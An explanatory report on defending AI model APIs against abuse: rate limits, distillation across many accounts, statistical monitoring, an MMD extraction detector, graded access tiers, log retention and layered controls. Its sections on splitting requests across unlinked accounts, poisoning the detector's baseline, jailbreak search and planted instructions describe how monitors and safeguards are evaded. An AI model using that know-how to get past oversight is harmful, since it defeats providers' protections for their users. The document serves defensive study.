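A rate limit caps how fast a caller can send requests, and a quota caps the total over a longer period, such as a month. OWASP suggests judging a limit by how long an attack would take under it. At one request a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about a week, which gives the provider time to notice it.

The table applies the same limit to other attacks. The third row refers to LLMmap, a tool that can identify with over 95 per cent accuracy which of 42 model versions an application uses, according to Zhou and colleagues.

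| Attack | Requests needed | Time for one account at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing planted instructions to an assistant's user | None | No delay |
| Using a jailbreak that already works | 1 | No delay |
| Identifying the model behind an application | 8 | 8 minutes |
| Finding a jailbreak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the test on whole books | 258 | 4 hours |
| Finding a jailbreak for GPT-4.1, in the same test | 5,179 | 3.6 days |
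| Distillation on the scale Anthropic reported in February 2026 | 16 million | 30 years |

Dividing the work among 24,000 accounts, as Anthropic says the distillers did, cuts the time from 30 years to about 11 hours. OWASP therefore also recommends a cap on the combined usage of all callers. But a provider has to set that cap well above normal demand, or an attacker could use it up and lock everyone else out. OWASP warns against limits that could block safety-critical uses such as emergency dispatch.

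Identity checks make extra accounts more expensive. Suppose, with invented prices, that a working account costs a distiller $1 when the provider requires only an email address and $20 when it requires a verified identity. 24,000 accounts would then cost $480,000 instead of $24,000. That might deter a student but probably not a large company. The checks also turn away honest people without the right documents and leave the provider with new sensitive records to protect.

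Limiting the number of requests isn't enough when some cost far more to process than others. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called OverThink, in which the attacker plants decoy puzzles in text that a model retrieves. The model still answers the user's question correctly, but its hidden reasoning about the puzzles made it take up to 46 times as long in one test. The developer pays for the extra reasoning tokens, and the attacker may never send a request to the model. A cap on output tokens would limit the bill, but it would also cut off answers to some difficult, legitimate questions.

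### How weak evidence adds up

A provider that monitors an account can combine many clues that would mean little alone. As in membership inference, the evidence in each clue is a likelihood ratio, which here compares an abusive account with an honest one. Taking logarithms lets the provider add the clues together:

odds of abuse after = odds before × e^(sum of the log-likelihood ratios)

If each request adds 0.05 to the natural log of the odds that an account is abusive, an abusive account is only about 5 per cent more likely than an honest one to send any given request. That difference is too small to justify blocking a customer. But 200 independent requests add 10, which multiplies the odds of abuse by about 22,000.

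If the same 200 requests come from 200 accounts that the provider can't link, each account's odds rise by a factor of only 1.05. The total evidence is the same, but the provider can't combine it against any one account. This is why distillers buy accounts in bulk. Shared payment cards, network addresses and timing are valuable to defenders because they can link those accounts.

Even a factor of 22,000 may not be enough to justify a ban. If one account in 100,000 is abusive, 200 such requests raise the probability that an account is abusive to only about 18 per cent. The provider would need about 230 requests to reach 50 per cent and 320 to reach 99 per cent.

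These calculations also assume that the requests are independent. If the account keeps rewording the same few questions, so that its 200 requests amount to only 20 independent pieces of evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7.

Wrongly linking accounts is just as dangerous. Customers of one reseller may share a network address and a payment method, so a provider that treated them as one person would count the requests of a customer who is distilling the model against an unrelated customer.

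### Detecting extraction in combined traffic

A provider may detect that someone is copying its model before it can tell who. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested a method that compares a batch of incoming requests with past traffic the provider believes is harmless.

The software first converts each request into an embedding. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a measure of how differently two groups are distributed:

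MMD² = average similarity within the past traffic + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both groups come from the same mixture of requests, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose instead that the averages are 0.60 within the past traffic, 0.70 within the window and 0.55 between them. The result is 0.20, because the new requests resemble one another more than they resemble the past traffic.

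The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and choosing the value that 95 per cent of the results fell below, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. This threshold should wrongly flag about 5 per cent of harmless windows, and the rate was 5.3 per cent when the software compared each window with a single reference batch. Averaging over 20 reference batches smoothed out chance differences and reduced the rate to 0.3 per cent.

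The tests covered 14 pairings of attack and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news stories and real conversations with chatbots. Each window held 1,500 queries. The table compares MMD with Mahalanobis distance, an older measure that scores each query by its distance from the centre of normal traffic.

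| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

MMD is the more usable of the two, because the other method flags one harmless window in seven and operators would soon ignore it. MMD works best when the provider can first sort traffic by account or network, so that attackers make up a large share of some windows. Without sorting, their share is probably much less than 5 per cent of requests to a big provider. Smaller windows don't solve this problem. On five of the pairings, when attackers made up 5 per cent of the traffic, cutting the window from 1,500 queries to 100 reduced the detection rate from 74.4 to 1.2 per cent.

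The test was also easier than monitoring a general-purpose chatbot. In many pairings, the normal traffic came from a single task, such as rating film reviews, so passages derived from an encyclopaedia stood out. The online shop's assistant is similar because it mostly gets questions about orders. If a provider's customers asked about everything, its normal traffic would be much more varied, and a harmless customer's new project might look like an attack.

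At 10 million requests a day, a provider would fill about 6,700 windows of 1,500 requests each and get about 20 false alarms. An alarm would not show which requests in the window were suspicious.

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose their queries to look more normal. In the one setting tested, this reduced detection at a 5 per cent share from 84 per cent to between 70 and 78 per cent, but detection remained at 100 per cent once the share reached 10 per cent. Choosing queries this way also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe these attackers as representative and expect that stronger ones could do better.

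The detector's worst weakness is its reliance on past traffic as a baseline. When attackers sent 5 per cent of the supposedly harmless reference queries, the detector treated that mixture as normal. It flagged 62.7 per cent of clean windows but only 0.3 per cent of windows with a 5 per cent attacker share. A distiller who was already active when the provider collected its baseline could therefore go almost undetected, while clean traffic often set off false alarms.

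### One model with two sets of safeguards

Many requests in biology and cybersecurity are useful to both defenders and attackers, so monitoring alone can't always determine whether an answer is safe to give. Providers have begun to base that decision partly on who is asking. In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those subjects, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

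The arrangement began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers deliberately cautious, which sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but a biomedical researcher would have triggered them constantly. Vetting lets the provider help that researcher without loosening the rules for everyone.

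Approval can also lift only some of a model's safeguards. Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. This applies the principle of least privilege, already used for API keys, to what a model will answer. Someone who took over a biologist's account would still face the cybersecurity safeguards.

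OpenAI has similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra. Astra is the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company plans to widen access and relax these safeguards for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

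#### Who decides

The provider chooses most of the people who get extra access, but governments have a growing role. Anthropic said in June that it would expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the American government. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is currently limited to certain American organisations. Governments can also take access away. The export-control order did this three days after Fable 5's release.

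A provider can reasonably start with a small group that it can supervise. But a hospital in Kenya faces many of the same hackers as a hospital in Ohio, and under these rules it has to defend itself with the weaker version. Providers also have a commercial reason to approve large customers first. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make approval decisions easier to trust. Liu and colleagues recommend human review and appeals for customers whom a monitoring system flags, and rejected applicants have an equally good claim to both.

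#### When a trusted account is stolen

Graded access makes a few accounts much more valuable to thieves. If each of 200 approved users has a 1 per cent chance of losing their credentials in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 per cent. With 20 users, it is 18 per cent. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor in April, so this isn't a remote possibility.

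A thief who takes over a trusted account also gets its permissive safeguards, so the classifiers that would have stopped him on Fable may let him through. The provider therefore has to rely more on monitoring, which is easier with only a few hundred trusted accounts. It can learn what each one normally does and telephone the owner when something changes. It can also tie each account to particular machines and make logins expire quickly, but neither measure helps if the thief controls the owner's computer.

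An agent that follows planted instructions can misuse a trusted account without anyone stealing it. OWASP recommends having an external way to cut off an agent's credentials and tools that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

Monitoring that adds up evidence over weeks requires keeping records for weeks, and stored prompts are themselves a target. If the shop's assistant handles 100,000 requests a month, an attacker who breaks into a 30-day log gets about 100,000 prompts, compared with about 3,300 from a one-day log.

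Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies storing conversations for 30 days by citing attacks that are visible only across multiple requests. One jailbreaking method sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If each has a 1 per cent chance, at least one of 300 will succeed 95 per cent of the time. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open flagged ones, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

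These rules reduce the risk from curious employees more than the risk from a serious break-in. They also conflict with promises that many regulated companies have made to their own customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that in June the company ruled out zero data retention wherever customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

In September, Anthropic offered a compromise. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which business customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for misuse over a rolling period and sends any warnings to the customer, without Anthropic's employees needing to read the text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must then find staff to handle the warnings.

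This design suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen, a problem Anthropic says it has already seen, because the bank wants to be warned. It is much weaker against a dishonest customer, who would receive the warning about their own behaviour. The announcement also doesn't explain how the system would connect requests from several customers whose logs sit in separate accounts. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. For these customers, Anthropic has therefore accepted the gap in detection that it gave as the reason for its rule.

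OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, an automated review it previewed in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until OpenAI published the technical details, which it planned to do in September, outsiders couldn't check whether the system hid prompts from the company's staff. OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps because American law requires it to report them.

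A provider could in principle keep a running score of the evidence that each account is abusive and delete the text of its requests. If each request had a log-likelihood ratio of 0.05, five requests a day would multiply the odds that an account was abusive by about 1,800 in a month, and the score would take up only a few bytes. But a reviewer couldn't check whether a high score was a mistake, and the provider couldn't search old requests when it learned of a new attack. Keeping embeddings would preserve more information but protect privacy less, because some of them can reveal the original text.

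Some records may still exist even with zero retention by the provider. OWASP says European rules on AI and on financial firms call for keeping some records for years.

### Controls that weaken one another

Adding a control can weaken another. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Debenedetti and colleagues showing that deduplication and output filters can reveal what was in a model's training data, even when the model has a proven privacy guarantee.

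Suppose a company removes every letter that has a near copy elsewhere in its training set, then trains with differential privacy at ε = 1. An outsider contributes ten letters that each closely resemble one customer's complaint but don't closely resemble one another. The software deletes all ten if the complaint is in the set and keeps them all if it isn't. Because one person's record determines whether ten others stay in the training set, the effective guarantee is closer to ε = 10, which puts almost no limit on leakage.

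A filter that blocks any answer matching the training data can reveal what that data contains, because a blocked answer confirms that a particular text, such as a private letter, was in it. An attacker may then need only one request to infer membership, instead of many reference models. A filter list that also included many texts from outside the training data would reveal less but block more legitimate answers.

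Some processors keep data encrypted so that even the provider's staff can't read it, and Zhou and colleagues report that this slows most language-model requests by less than 7 per cent. But if the software on those processors shares a prefix cache between customers, one customer can still detect another's prompt by timing replies. None of the 120 studies in the survey tested whether such a system stays confidential.

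Strong privacy can also disable misuse controls. Cryptographic methods let a model answer a prompt the provider never sees, so the provider can't run an ordinary safety classifier on it. The conflict is mostly theoretical for now because these methods are slow. One system took about five minutes to produce each token on a model with 7 billion parameters.

Even controls that don't interfere may add less protection than their separate test results suggest:

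P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If each of two classifiers misses 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If their mistakes overlap, so that the second misses 80 per cent of the attacks the first missed, 8 per cent get past both. Two language models with similar training are likely to share blind spots. A classifier and a rule that blocks refunds after 30 days share very few, because the rule applies however the request is worded.

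### How well researchers have tested 50 defences

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that researchers had tested only 15 (30 per cent) on a production service, whereas 45 of 70 studies of attacks and measurements (64 per cent) had used one. The difference arises because anyone can attack a commercial model, but only the provider can install most defences in it. Even so, a defence may have worked only on an open model that its inventors ran themselves.

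Twenty of the defences were meant to prevent jailbreaks, prompt injection or harmful fine-tuning. Researchers had tested five of these fully against attackers who adapted to them, seven partly and eight not at all. These gaps matter because Nasr and colleagues, in a separate study that Zhou and colleagues cite, broke all 12 defences they attacked. Their success rates were above 90 per cent against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

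The counts don't measure how secure commercial services are, because providers combine defences and keep some of their own tests private.

Of the 50 defences in the review, customers can install 20 themselves, including CaMeL and other systems that restrict an agent's tools. They cannot install any of the ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider. None of the 50 defences addresses attacks that run up costs, so a developer has to rely on ordinary quotas and spending caps.

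### What OWASP, NIST and RAND recommend

OWASP gives the most detailed advice on abuse through the endpoint. It recommends limits on each caller and on all callers combined, records of who asked what, and planned responses ranging from slowing an account to shutting down a system.

RAND offers a shorter checklist that a small company could work through in an afternoon. Besides separate keys with minimal privileges, it recommends monitoring for misuse, a clear way to report harmful answers and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. Rate limits appear on neither of its two lists for deployed systems. Automated detection of unusual traffic appears only on the list for internal systems, which is odd because public endpoints have far more unknown users.

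The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and its accompanying profile for generative AI help an organisation decide which risks to manage. According to Zhou and colleagues, the two documents cover privacy, information security and the labelling of AI-generated content, but don't list resource abuse as a risk. OWASP's top-ten list includes resource abuse and treats copying a model through its API as part of the same problem.

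The three therefore mostly complement one another. The shop could use NIST's framework to assign responsibility, RAND's checklist to find missing basics and OWASP's guidance to set the actual limits. But none of the seven groups of standards and laws that Zhou and colleagues examined requires providers to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used.

### The main control for each attack

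The table uses four labels for the kind of assurance a control offers. Mathematical assurance comes from a proof that covers every attack within its assumptions. Structural assurance comes from withholding information or enforcing a rule in ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Statistical assurance comes from a test with a measurable error rate. Empirical assurance means the control has worked in trials so far.

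| Attack | Main control | Type of assurance | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering parameters from scores | Withhold scores and logit bias | Structural | Other settings may leak scores |
| Distillation | Account checks, quotas and monitoring across accounts | Statistical and empirical | Many unlinked accounts, and logs bought from real customers |
| Extracting training data | Deduplication and output filters | Empirical | Distinctive single copies and near-exact answers |
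| Membership inference | Differential privacy | Mathematical | Weak when ε is large or records repeat |
| Leaking system prompts | Keep secrets out of the context | Structural | Callers can still recover the instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Limited permissions, closed outgoing channels and fixed plans | Structural | False information, and tasks that must follow untrusted text |
| Cache timing | Separate caches | Structural | People who share one account |
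| Reading encrypted traffic | Padding and batching | Empirical | Patterns across a whole answer |
| Jailbreaks | Refusal training and classifiers | Empirical | A new method may work on the first try |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Screening of training examples and separate classifiers | Empirical | Models trained to pass the provider's tests |
| Software flaws and stolen keys | Patches, network limits and capped keys | Structural | Unknown flaws, and thieves already inside the network |
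| Theft of a trusted account | Narrow approval and close monitoring | Structural and empirical | A thief who uses the owner's computer and copies normal behaviour |
| Running up costs | Token and spending caps | Structural | Honest users lose service when the cap is reached |
| Swapping models or overbilling | Statistical audits | Statistical | Closed models with no reference copy, and hidden token counts |
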